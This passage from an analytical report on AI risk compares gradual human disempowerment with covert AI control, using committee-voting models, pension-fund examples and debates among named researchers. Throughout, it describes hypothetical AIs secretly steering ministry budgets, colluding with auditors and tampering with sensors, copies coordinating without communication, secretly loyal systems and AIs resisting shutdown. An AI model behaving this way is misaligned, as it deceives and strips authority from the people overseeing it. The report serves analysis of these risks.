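| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement of a human member with an AI removes six of the 10 all-human coalitions. The second leaves only one, and the third leaves none. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same throughout, so of the three measures, only their composition changes. Humans can still outvote the AI members until the third replacement, so an organisation that waited for a dramatic change in who wins votes would notice much later than one that counted all-human coalitions.

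Removing humans without replacing them concentrates power in fewer people but does not pass it to AI. If the committee shrinks to three people, any two can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human and smaller than before. If it shrinks to one official, she decides everything.

The counts also depend on how the AI members behave. Suppose two AIs sit with three humans, and each human is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. If the AIs always vote alike, they lose only when all three humans oppose them, so they win seven votes out of eight on average. If the committee has three AIs and two humans, and the AIs always vote alike, they decide every question. Under the rules there are still 10 minimal coalitions, but each includes at least one AI. Because the AIs never split, only the coalition of all three matters in practice, and the two humans have only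 nominal authority.

AI members could vote alike without any plan, especially if they are copies of one model. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a few companies and models will probably dominate the supply of AI agents, at least at first. Decisions that millions of different people used to make would then in effect come from a handful of sources. Kim and colleagues found that different models' mistakes overlap, which suggests that buying from three suppliers would only partly solve the problem. A count of coalitions would look the same whether the AIs agreed because of secret cooperation or similar training.

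Whoever controls the agenda can decide the outcome of a vote even when every winning coalition is made up of humans. For example, five human committee members might have to spend a surplus on hospitals, data centres or tax cuts. Two of them rank hospitals first, data centres second and tax cuts third. Another two rank data centres first, tax cuts second and hospitals third. The fifth ranks tax cuts first, hospitals second and data centres third. In pairwise votes, hospitals beat data centres by 3 to 2, data centres beat tax cuts by 4 to 1, and tax cuts beat hospitals by 3 to 2, so whichever option enters last wins. If the committee votes first on tax cuts against hospitals, tax cuts win, but they then lose to data centres.

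An AI that draws up the timetable therefore picks the result without casting a vote or hiding an option. It would choose the order deliberately in the covert story, while in the gradual story it might put data centres last because their cost estimates took longest to prepare. Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, since people do not miss options they have never seen. Counting the committee's members would not reveal this control, so Moon and Boudreaux also want evaluations of whether AI systems shape the alternatives people choose from.

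The model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive coalition must contain a minimal one, so if only one minimal coalition exists, no group can settle anything without every member of that coalition. This includes the choice of who should decide in future, so an end state made up of AI systems would be hard to leave. Whether the end state is alarming depends on who belongs to the coalition. A committee of five humans that requires unanimity also has just one minimal coalition, consisting of all five members, but AI has not disempowered any of them.

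The model works best where rules specify who can decide, as in a committee, a court or a chain of military command. Moon and Boudreaux say that the metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes, but the decisive coalitions behind the price of housing or the popularity of a belief are much harder to list. Kulveit and colleagues place much of the loss in markets and culture, where nobody votes. The argument about competition is also still needed to explain why an organisation would replace the third committee member after seeing what happened with the first two.

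### Organised resistance

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out political conflict and, more broadly, that they extend current trends in technology and economics without specifying the social mechanisms that carry those trends forward or stop them. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt only briefly and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s as precedents for resistance. More recently, American screenwriters used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI may organise better than earlier displaced workers did, because many are highly skilled professionals.

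Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates labour markets more heavily than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate. Early choices can also fix a country's path for a long time, as when Britain settled a dispute over railway gauges by law in 1846. The "global and permanent" loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen under all these systems. People might even resist superhuman AI before it exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect the technology, and that redirects or stops its development.

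This criticism is right that there is a gap in the argument. Organised resistance lowers *k* in the earlier sum, and Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to think the reduction would be too small to matter. A law that required human managers throughout an industry would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of keeping them, at least within one country. The argument needs to explain why people would not pass such laws, or why the laws would fail.

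The historical cases are too weak to establish Jedlička's conclusion. He acknowledges that the machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects, and the mills and threshing machines still spread. Conflict can also speed up delegation, since a government afraid of riots has a reason to buy automated surveillance. Jedlička himself imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and income depend on the growth of AI and who therefore defend it against its opponents. Such a bloc would help explain how delegation could continue for decades in a democracy, which Kulveit and colleagues leave rather vague.

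Jedlička calls the forecasts of gradual scenarios "rather unlikely", but he also says that his framework is not a complete predictive model and does not rule out their outcome. His mechanisms make a smooth decline implausible, but the argument from need and competition could still hold despite strikes, riots and reversals if people lost enough of the important contests. He allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them. The outcome of such a revolt would depend heavily on when it happened. While the state still needs people as soldiers, taxpayers and clerks, they can bring it to a halt by staying at home. If the state no longer needed them a generation later, the same protest might not disrupt it at all.

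## Can it happen if every AI serves its user?

An AI is user-aligned if it does what the person or organisation it works for wants. Researchers call this "single-single alignment" when one AI serves one person. Such an AI could warn people that they were losing power, perhaps early enough that they would not have to revolt. Kulveit and colleagues believe humans could lose control of their institutions even if developers learned to build such systems. Critics reply that the loss would either not happen or leave a few people holding the power everyone else had lost. If they are right, gradual disempowerment is not a separate danger, and preventing it is a job for people who already work on misaligned AI and power concentration.

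### The argument from self-interest

Soon after the paper came out in January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised an objection that one of its authors admitted they had not directly addressed. It has four steps:

1. The people who run companies and governments have user-aligned AI that is good at forecasting.
2. They ask it what would threaten their power, for example when someone proposes putting an AI in charge of a company.
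3. It tells them.
4. They want to keep their power, so they block the changes that would end it.

At least some humans therefore stay in control. They don't have to cooperate or care about humanity, since self-interest is enough reason for a shareholder to vote against a plan that would make her shares worthless. Greenblatt also expects mistakes to stay local. If one company's AI began to serve some other purpose, other people's advisers would notice and could take the company to court. Even if the AI kept everything it controlled, it would have only part of the world's resources.

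Greenblatt thinks an AI could make every decision in running a company without disempowering anyone, as long as people ultimately decide how to spend the profits.

The first step assumes that AI will be good at predicting long-term political change. But companies build what sells, and a system could be excellent at running warehouses but poor at predicting how automated warehouses will change politics over 30 years. Some of Greenblatt's allies answer that if very capable AI can't foresee the problem, human researchers have little hope of solving it either. That may be a reason for pessimism about solutions, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller.

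The economist Tyler Cowen objected on different grounds in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He asked when humans had ever been in control, and pointed out that any individual already has almost no bargaining power if society unites against her. Societies rarely unite like that, and Cowen saw no reason to expect AI systems in rival countries to do so. He thought "checks and balances forever" more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that checks and balances among AIs would not protect humans, just as those among humans do not keep monkeys alive. He added that Kulveit and colleagues never assume that AI systems act together. On their account, competition pushes humans out, so more competition between AIs would not protect anyone.

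### Who would end up with the power?

Greenblatt's conclusion is only about some humans. He thinks AI could help a few people gain far more power, and that most people might soon be out of work. He does not expect a typical person to find his argument reassuring.

Another sceptic in the same discussion asked how owners in particular could lose out. If AI runs the companies and shareholders own them, the profits go to the shareholders, who can spend them on art or anything else. And if people were starving while their government spent money on useless AI projects, a politician could win an election by promising to stop the spending. The sceptic asked for one concrete story, even a crude one, in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human shares, rather than with shareholders, officials or a dictator.

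Critch's Production Web comes close to an example, but if its AI were aligned with its users, the puzzled board members could ask it whether their companies still served humanity. Christiano had made much the same point against an earlier story of this kind, arguing that AI executives who were really aligned with their shareholders would see the harm coming and coordinate to avoid it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, still describe the danger as one to humanity as a whole.

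The decline of the aristocracy is a partial counterexample to the idea that self-interest is enough. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett attributed that decline to the industrial revolution. He was arguing that a peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing, but the case also bears on Greenblatt's fourth step. British aristocrats had money, education and control of the House of Lords, and they could see what was happening. In 1911 the Lords still voted to give up their veto over most laws, because the government had threatened to create enough new peers to outvote them. A group can understand a threat to its power and still have no better option than to accept the loss. But the power went to other humans, so the case doesn't show that all humans could lose it together.

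It may matter little to someone who has lost all influence whether a dictator or an AI has gained it, but the two outcomes differ in who could still change course. In Moon and Boudreaux's counts, the outcome Greenblatt expects would appear as smaller coalitions made up entirely of humans.

Rule by a few people might not last either. A single ruler with obedient AI could be hard to dislodge, but several rulers would compete, and a country that spent heavily on its citizens could fall behind one that spent only on power. How much this matters depends on the cost of keeping people alive and comfortable. One estimate from the discussion put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 per cent of world output. Food alone is a low standard, but if output grew a hundredfold, today's entire standard of living would also cost 1 per cent. A ruler could afford that, although one in a close arms race might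 be unwilling to spend even that much.

### AI that works for the organisation

One of the paper's authors replied to Greenblatt that organisations, more than individuals, develop and deploy AI. An AI faithful to a ministry follows that ministry's mandate and procedures. If the ministry already serves citizens less well than it appears to, the AI will make it better at whatever it does instead of serving them.

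Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI with something like a charity's mission statement would be dangerous, but he thought the people in charge were too shrewd to allow it. The other side doubted that leaders have that much control. A prime minister or chief executive spends much of her time serving the institution she heads. In return she gets status, money and some of its power, often without noticing the bargain. If she asks her AI how to stay in office, the honest answer may be to serve the institution even better.

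This is a fair description of many leaders, but most of the constraints on a prime minister today come from other people, such as her party, her voters and her civil servants. Humans can run a government even if no single person does. The reply would be stronger once AI had replaced the party staff and the civil servants, because the institution she served would then have few people in it.

Faithful service to an organisation can also conflict with helping the person who asks. One participant imagined a user whose AI confirms that she is losing power and says that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then says it can't advise her on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are monitoring it, and offers her mental health advice instead. Developers have good reason to build in such refusals, since an AI that helped anyone overturn a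 government would be very useful to people plotting a coup, but the refusals could also obstruct people trying to take power back.

### What it costs to stay in charge

Even people who know what threatens their power may give it up if waiting for human approval puts their organisation behind its competitors. Greenblatt answered that owners need not approve every decision, and could ask for advice occasionally and leave the rest to the AI. That works if power changes hands in a few large steps that owners can recognise. In the finance ministry, power shifted through a long series of small purchases, none of which stood out as something to ask about.

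A critic of Greenblatt's view proposed a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI compete. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The critic predicted that team A would survive but its humans would lose power.

Greenblatt thought that if AI were aligned with its users, team B's condition would put it at almost no disadvantage. Its AI could seek power just as team A's does and still let the humans decide how to use that power in the long run. He then considered a case where nobody has yet solved alignment. Team B is anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and spends one month making its AI safe. It stays in front only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of (3 − 1)/6, or one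 in three. If the safety work succeeds half the time, team B wins with a trustworthy AI in one case out of six, compared with one in two if it had not needed the delay. Greenblatt regarded this as a serious loss, but attributed it to misaligned AI and to team A not caring about control.

He treats the delay as a one-time loss for team B, while his critics expect the loss to recur. Whether it recurs matters more than its size. Suppose people who insist on human control start with half of all resources. If they lose 30 per cent of theirs once and then grow as fast as everyone else, their share falls to 41 per cent and stays there. If they lose nothing at first but grow by 18 per cent a year while the others grow by 20, their share falls below 41 per cent after 22 years and to about 3 per cent after 200.

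The burden could recur because people have to check each new generation of AI. Even a user-aligned AI might offer to build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. Someone about to lose might well accept. After ten such successors, the chance that all of them are aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Greenblatt expects AI to get good enough at aligning its successors that this problem mostly goes away, but nobody has been able to test this yet.

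Mowshowitz goes further and argues that competition would force owners to give up control of their AI. He reasons that an AI given a goal and left to gather resources on its own will achieve more, so people who keep control will lose to people who don't. This doesn't quite follow, because an owner could leave an AI alone for years and still keep the right to recall it. Giving up that right would help only if holding it were a handicap, as it might be if trading partners preferred AI systems whose promises no owner could cancel. Mowshowitz's argument depends on this handicap being large, but he does not show that it would be.

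### Copying a rival's strategy

Greenblatt's answer about team B draws on an older idea. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagined that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. One might hope that humans would then decide how to use at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources in the long run. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued for this by dividing the humans into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each can expect the same share. Since the shares add up to one, the AI can expect 1/100 and the humans 99/100.

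The argument works only if groups of humans with aligned AI are as good at gaining influence as an unaligned AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they would be, because they could use an equivalent of any plan the unaligned AI could use. They would gain flexible influence, meaning resources they could later use for whatever they turned out to want.

The name comes from a mathematical proof about the board game Hex. The first player must have a winning strategy, because if the second player had one, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. The proof does not show what the strategy is. Humans could similarly have a good plan available that nobody finds or carries out.

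The assumption can also fail because people want to live well now, while an AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything it has. In Christiano's example, humans invest only a tenth of their resources in long-term influence, so they invest 9.9 units for every unit the AI invests, and the AI's share rises from 1 per cent to 1/10.9, or about 9 per cent. Christiano considered this a one-time loss, which a majority might partly recover by taxing savers. Violence is harder to copy, because a hostile AI could start a pandemic and humans could not respond in kind, since computers don't get ill. Humans also can't strike first at an AI they don't know is hostile.

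In gradual disempowerment, the rival may be a company that has dropped human control to grow faster, rather than a rogue AI. Another company can copy its factories and trading methods, but it can't copy the lack of human control while keeping its own humans in control. Strategy-stealing therefore supports Greenblatt only if human control slows growth very little, which his critics deny.

### Users who want the wrong thing

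In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects what its user wants now will also respect the user's mistakes, and may lose to a rival that has no such user. The user may not understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to approve copying it. Christiano replied that he meant what users would want on reflection, such as gaining influence and staying in control. Wei Dai suspected him of using a narrow idea of preferences to argue that the AI is safe and a broad one to argue that it can compete.

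The same ambiguity affects Greenblatt's second step. An AI that follows only its user's immediate requests may never bring up the subject of power. An AI that acts on what the user would want after long reflection will bring it up, but it has also started to decide for the user what she really wants.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, expressed the pessimistic view as a "law of conservation of wisdom", meaning that an AI doesn't make unwise preferences wise by satisfying them. People want to keep their comforting beliefs and avoid trouble, but they also want to be alive and free in 30 years. An AI can't satisfy all of these wishes if they conflict, so someone could end up powerless even if her AI obeyed her. Developers could build AI that favours users' more considered wishes, but then the developers would be supplying the wisdom, and the AI would be steering people by design.

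Some people would take good advice, and their influence might prevent a total loss. If only one person in a hundred listened, humans might keep a hundredth of the influence they could have had, which would still be terrible. This helps less when nearly everyone has to act. In one of Byrnes's examples, half of US government officials ask their AI how to avoid outlawing Covid tests early in a pandemic, while the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment. Testing may well remain illegal, even though every AI did what its user asked.

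### A pension fund's votes

Suppose 100 equally large pension funds own most big companies. Each fund has an AI manager that votes its shares and faithfully serves its members' financial interests. The managers can press companies to replace their staff with AI. When one fund does this, each of its own members gains £300 a year in higher returns, but every member of all 100 funds loses £5 a year through lower wages and poorer public services. The manager recommends it because its own members each gain a net £295 a year.

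If all 100 funds do the same, the yearly result for each member is

300 − (100 × 5) = −£200

A fund that held back alone would leave its members with a loss of £495, so its AI would be right to advise against it. The members have loyal AI and accurate advice, and their funds act on it, yet they still end up poorer and with less bargaining power at work. One of the paper's authors had this kind of trap in mind when he granted that a truly aligned AI would try to help its user avoid a destructive race. He thought the result would depend on how hard it was to coordinate, and that people might knowingly enter a very damaging trap.

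On Greenblatt's view, the AI managers would also point out that everyone gains £200 if the funds agree to stop. A hundred funds with expert negotiators might well reach an agreement, or persuade a government to impose one. If they did neither, the members would be poorer but would still own the companies, and could appoint new trustees and change how the funds vote. If the trustees took advantage of inattentive members, the trustees would gain the power.

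Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the AI managers work for the funds. Trustees have legal duties to their members, and an AI might warn them that sacrificing returns to protect workers' influence would breach those duties. Any fund that broke the agreement would gain £295 per member and attract savers from the others. Members could ask their own AI about this, but many would ask only which fund pays the largest pension.

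This makes it believable that the members would lose influence, but not that every human would. As long as the funds pay pensions, people have money to spend. That could change if funds kept their profits permanently, or if the law allowed AI systems to own property. One of the paper's authors expected limits on AI's legal rights to be among the first protections to weaken. Neither he nor Mowshowitz explains why every owner would give up the money, even those whose AI had told them what they would lose. Greenblatt has not shown that owners who refused could keep up with those who agreed.

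## What counts as a controlling agent

In the pension fund example, nobody organised the 100 funds to always vote the same way. Each AI manager was serving its own members, and all of them faced the same incentives. An investigator who noticed the pattern might still suspect that someone had organised it. The investigator could make the opposite mistake at the finance ministry, where thousands of slightly low revenue forecasts might look like ordinary errors but serve a single plan.

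In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished two kinds of explanation that would correct these mistakes. An invisible-hand explanation shows that something that looks designed came about without anyone intending it. A hidden-hand explanation shows that facts that look unconnected came from somebody's design. Nozick took the popularity of conspiracy theories as a sign that some people find hidden-hand explanations satisfying.

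Edna Ullmann-Margalit added in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1978) that a good explanation of an unplanned result must describe the ordinary steps by which people who wanted something else would have produced it, not just say that nobody planned it. Money is the standard example. Traders accept goods they can easily pass on, such as silver, and silver gets easier to pass on as more traders accept it, until it has become money. Ullmann-Margalit also separated the question of how a pattern arose from why it survives, since an arrangement that someone set up for one purpose may last for different reasons.

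Gradual disempowerment is an invisible-hand explanation of how humans lose effective authority, and covert AI control is a hidden-hand explanation of the same loss.

### The goal question and the replacement question

Choosing between these explanations means asking what would have happened if one thing had been different:

1. The goal question: if this AI had had other goals, would the institutions have acted differently?
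2. The replacement question: if a rival product had done the same job, would the outcome have been the same?

For a controlling agent, the answer to the goal question is yes and to the replacement question is no. In gradual disempowerment, the answers are reversed.

An AI can have a goal and influence a ministry without controlling it. Every forecasting tool has an objective, and a tool designed above all to avoid overestimates will lead the minister to a different budget from one designed to be right on average. But neither budget serves the tool's objective, which concerns only the forecast. An AI's goals explain what a ministry does only if the ministry would have moved towards whatever goals the AI had. For example, if an AI that wanted data centres were in control, the country would have got more hospitals had the AI wanted hospitals instead.

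An AI might also aim for something that would have happened without it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By that definition, an AI that aims for more data centres does not control how many are built if the ministry would have built just as many with any other software. The replacement question reveals this case, which someone asking only the goal question could miss.

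Chin and colleagues also think that control requires a loop in which the controller senses what is happening, decides what to do next, intervenes, and repeats this until the goal is met. Their definition covers any actor that can set goals, human or not, so it suggests a practical check on an AI too. If a new minister cancelled the data centres, a controlling agent would notice and try another route, perhaps by presenting the same buildings as a defence project, while a biased forecasting tool would carry on as before.

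The two questions have four possible pairs of answers.

| Would other goals have changed the outcome? | Would a rival product have led to the same outcome? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The AI is a controlling agent |
| No | Yes | Pressures on the institution, as in gradual disempowerment |
| No | No | A quirk of one product, such as a bias in its forecasts |
| Yes | Yes | The rival has the same goal, or arrived too late to change anything |

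The last pair shows that an AI can be steering an institution even though replacing it would make no difference. The replacement may share its aim, or the ministry may replace it only after the data centres are running. A fair test compares the AI with an ordinary product that lacks the hidden aim and has done the job from the start.

The questions can be asked about what the ministry does, such as how much it spends on computing, or about whether the minister could change it. An AI's aim may explain the spending completely, while the minister would have been just as helpless with any other product because her economists had retired. Separating these two outcomes clears up the confusion in several of the hard cases below.

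### What the test does not depend on

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compared seven stories about how AI might take over. They used "takeover" more broadly than this report does, to mean any scenario in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables were enough to tell the stories apart: how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what kind of misalignment is involved. They also listed agency, the ability to pursue large objectives through long plans, but it did not help separate the stories because the AIs in all seven have it.

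An AI can be an agent without being a controlling agent. In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one AI plans skilfully to reduce reported crime and another to raise wealth on paper, but nobody plans the society that results.

Speed is a poor guide to whether there is a controlling agent. In one of the seven stories, from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, AI improves slowly, without any sudden jump. One system buys more hardware than its competitors and invests more in improving itself, until it can defeat all opposition and is the single agent in charge. Critch's "flash economy" is much faster. Several AI systems become superintelligent within months, and people depend on them completely by the second year, but each system runs a large part of one industry and none directs the economy as a whole.

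The flash economy also shows why counting systems is not enough. Its AIs act as one agent on some matters and as several on the rest. Their agreement to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors explains why they don't fight each other and why people can't play one AI off against another, but it doesn't explain what each industry produces.

Whether an AI is misaligned doesn't settle whether there is a controlling agent either. Clarke and Martin distinguish outer misalignment, where training rewards the wrong thing, from inner misalignment, where the AI learns a goal other than the one that training rewarded. They doubt that the difference would matter much in practice once a single superintelligence was in charge. It doesn't matter much for the goal question either, because the goal question is about what an AI's goals explain, not where they came from. The pension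 funds' AI managers were aligned with their users, and together they controlled nothing. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is also aligned with its user, but in that case the dictator is a controlling agent.

An AI that ruled openly would still be a controlling agent, because secrecy determines only whether its control is covert. Gradual disempowerment can be as hard to notice as a deliberate plot, especially for people who never saw how ministries worked before the change.

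### How definitions of loss of control treat intention

Officials and researchers often discuss these dangers as "loss of control", but they disagree about whether anyone has to intend it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments by a large international group of experts, does not mention intention in its definition. It defines a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and people have no obvious way to regain it.

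The *International AI Safety Report* then divides such scenarios into active and passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown, whether or not someone designed or instructed them to. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or stop checking because they trust the results. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. The passive form is close to gradual disempowerment, but the report spends nearly all of its chapter on the active form and acknowledges that researchers have studied the passive form very little. The following year's edition kept both terms but moved the passive form into a footnote, which refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy for similar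 scenarios.

Active and passive loss of control do not quite correspond to covert control and gradual disempowerment, because the active/passive distinction depends on how an AI behaves towards its overseers. An AI that fought to stay switched on would be active even if it had no influence over any institution. An AI that secretly steered a finance ministry might never need to disable a monitor, because officials who trusted its advice would have stopped monitoring it. An outside observer could mistake covert control for a passive loss of control for years.

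The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition doesn't require intent, although the Code lists deception and power-seeking among the possible origins. Because the definition concerns control of a model, it leaves out much of gradual disempowerment. For example, a ministry might be able to shut down any of its AI systems but be unable to produce a budget without them.

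*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such definitions and finds no consensus. It also quotes a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which covers AI that departs from its instructions, pursues goals its designers did not intend or subverts oversight. The pension funds' managers did none of these. The paper proposes ranking scenarios by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to stop). Neither measure depends on whether anyone intended the harm. The paper leaves out human disempowerment because Stix and colleagues considered it too uncertain.

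*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), an earlier paper by the control paper's first author, treats intention as its own category. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and sudden loss of control as "variable", since a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe by competently carrying out plans without intending harm. But Chin also attributes the sudden form to a single agent and the gradual form to many, so a single patient AI has no obvious place in the scheme.

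Chin's historical comparisons have the same problem. Chin compares sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 1973, which officers planned in secret and carried out quickly, and the gradual form to the US stock market crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion in value. Nobody planned the crash, and it took less than half an hour, but it followed years in which traders had handed more of the market to algorithms. The two examples therefore differ in several ways at once, and neither resembles an AI that spends ten years steering budgets.

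Other researchers focus on what people lose, whatever the AI is doing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes loss of control as a matter of degree, which can build up through drift and dependency without any single event. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, because AI may only disrupt the things people rely on to reach their goals. This is the right starting point for the gradual scenario. An investigator who assumed that control always passes to someone would conclude that a ministry no person could direct had a secret ruler, and would try only to identify that ruler.

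### Many AIs that keep up appearances

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a difficult case because it involves widespread deception in which a single deceiver is hard to identify. As Clarke and Martin summarise it, developers train AI systems to make the world look good to human judges. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors who assess the value of its output, and together they report excellent quarterly results without any revenue to support them. People respond by adding sensors and penalising collusion, which works for a while. As the systems become more capable, they find it easier to control what the sensors show than to improve what the sensors measure. Eventually the systems kill or disempower everyone, because that is the surest way to keep the world looking good.

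If the AI in one factory had wanted to report honestly, investigators would have learned the truth about that factory, but the AIs in the others would have kept deceiving them. A rival product would also have deceived them if its developers had trained it the same way. So no individual AI is a controlling agent for society as a whole, because each one deceives its own inspectors on purpose but need not intend to deceive the whole country.

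The answer changes if one considers all the systems together. The events in the story depend on the systems' goals, but that does not make the systems a single agent, just as human traders are not a single agent because trade depends on their wanting money. AIs count as one agent if they adjust their behaviour to help one another. The AIs that run and audit the factory do this, so they count as one agent with respect to its accounts. By the time the systems remove humans from power, they are probably acting as one on a much larger scale, since an AI in charge of one factory could hardly do it alone. The story is therefore much closer to gradual disempowerment at the start than at the end.

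### Copies that never communicate

Copies of one model might work in 50 ministries without exchanging messages. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that one model could influence decisions across many organisations in ways that might be "benign, subtle, inadvertent, or deliberately exploited". If all the copies underestimate revenue because of a flaw in their training, every ministry will cut its spending, and the pattern will look coordinated. The flaw is only a quirk of the product, and switching products would remove it.

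The case is harder to judge if the copies share a goal. Changing one copy's goal would change one ministry, while changing the model's goal would change all 50. Whether "the AI" controls the government then seems to depend on whether the term means the copy or the model.

It also helps to ask whether a copy would act differently if it believed the others had gone. If a national computing programme needed the support of 30 ministries, and any copy that promoted it risked exposure, a copy would have no reason to take the risk alone, but it would go ahead if it expected 49 others to reason as it did. People can coordinate without communicating to some extent. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported that many people, when asked where they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange a place, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station.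 Copies of one model would find this easier because each knows how the others think.

Copies that rely on one another like this are acting as a single agent, even though they have never communicated. But if each copy would promote computing in its own ministry regardless of what the others did, there are 50 controlling agents with the same preference, and none controls the whole government. Outsiders would struggle to tell these cases apart, just as they couldn't tell from a vote count why the AI members of a committee always agree.

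AI systems can also start out separate and begin to coordinate later. The ministries might let their AIs exchange revenue figures to save staff time. The AIs might then agree on common assumptions and, after a few years, settle most disputes between ministries before any minister hears about them. Nobody could name the day on which a set of tools became a group with a policy, but one can still ask whether the government would act differently if the AIs had agreed on something else. At first the answer would be no on nearly every subject, but it would become yes on more of them over time.

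### An AI that uses power others gave away

Suppose the finance ministry relies more and more on AI over ten years, until the minister can no longer reject a draft budget. The ministry then installs a new version of the AI, which happens to have a hidden aim and starts to move money into computing. The AI doesn't need to take authority from the minister, because she has already lost it.

The test gives different results for the two outcomes. The AI's aim explains the budget, which would have been different with another product, but it doesn't explain the minister's helplessness, since she would have been helpless anyway. Her helplessness therefore came from gradual disempowerment, and the AI used it for covert control. If she later tried to hire economists and the AI persuaded her that the country couldn't afford them, her helplessness would then depend partly on the AI.

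Stix and colleagues describe a similar condition at the scale of a whole society, which they call a "state of vulnerability". AI systems in this state have, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring most societies to this point unless people manage it carefully. The catalyst could be a misaligned AI or what they call a pure malfunction, meaning a failure unrelated to goals. A vulnerable ministry might therefore come under the secret control of an AI, or a malfunction might leave it with an incoherent budget.

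### Secretly loyal AI

A secretly loyal AI appears to serve an institution or the public but secretly serves a particular person or group. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how the head of an AI company, for example, could build such loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopt. If the ministry's budget software worked for the chief executive of the company that made it, the minister would see exactly what she sees in the story of covert AI control.

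One has to repeat the goal question until it reaches someone whose goals do not depend on anyone else's orders. Asked once, it identifies the software, since the budget would have been different if the software had had other goals. But the software's goals depend on the chief executive's. If he had wanted railways instead of data centres, the software would have pursued railways too, and the ministry would have built them. His own goals do not depend on anyone else's orders in this way, so he is the controlling agent, and this is power concentration and not covert AI control.

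He might not stay in that position. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a single person could give up control on purpose by telling a capable enough AI to resist all interference and ignore later requests. If the chief executive did this to protect his plan from rivals, the AI would become the controlling agent, and he could not change the plan if he later changed his mind. He could also lose control without giving such an order. An AI that reads everything for him and drafts all his instructions could leave him in much the same position as the minister. Whether anyone then controlled the ministry would depend on whether his AI had its own aims or only passed on his old preferences.

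### From one scenario to the other

Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment makes an AI takeover more likely. Gradual disempowerment gives AI systems access to budgets, weapons and correspondence that a scheming AI would otherwise have to gain by stealth. It also removes staff who might have noticed something odd, and teaches officials to accept recommendations they don't understand, which is the habit an AI needs most to rule covertly. An AI that would have chosen to obey while a ministry was full of economists might decide that covert control was worth trying after they had retired.

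Deliberate control can also turn into gradual disempowerment. Suppose auditors discover the scheming AI in the finance ministry and remove it. The ministry still can't write a budget by itself, so it buys another product, and the minister signs what that product drafts. Nobody is deliberately controlling the ministry any more, but the minister has not regained her authority. Ullmann-Margalit's distinction fits this case well, since a plan created the arrangement and dependence now preserves it.

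A scheming AI might encourage gradual disempowerment. It could advise a ministry to dismiss its economists and buy more software, and each purchase would look sensible. If competition would have forced the same purchases five years later, the AI's aim explains only why the minister lost her authority sooner.

Cases like these raise the question of how much of an outcome the AI's aim explains. Suppose data centres took 10 per cent of the budget before the ministry used AI. With an ordinary product, the share would have risen to 22 per cent, because other countries were building data centres too. With the scheming AI, it reaches 30 per cent. The part of the increase that depends on the AI's aim is then

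(30 − 22) / (30 − 10) = 40 per cent

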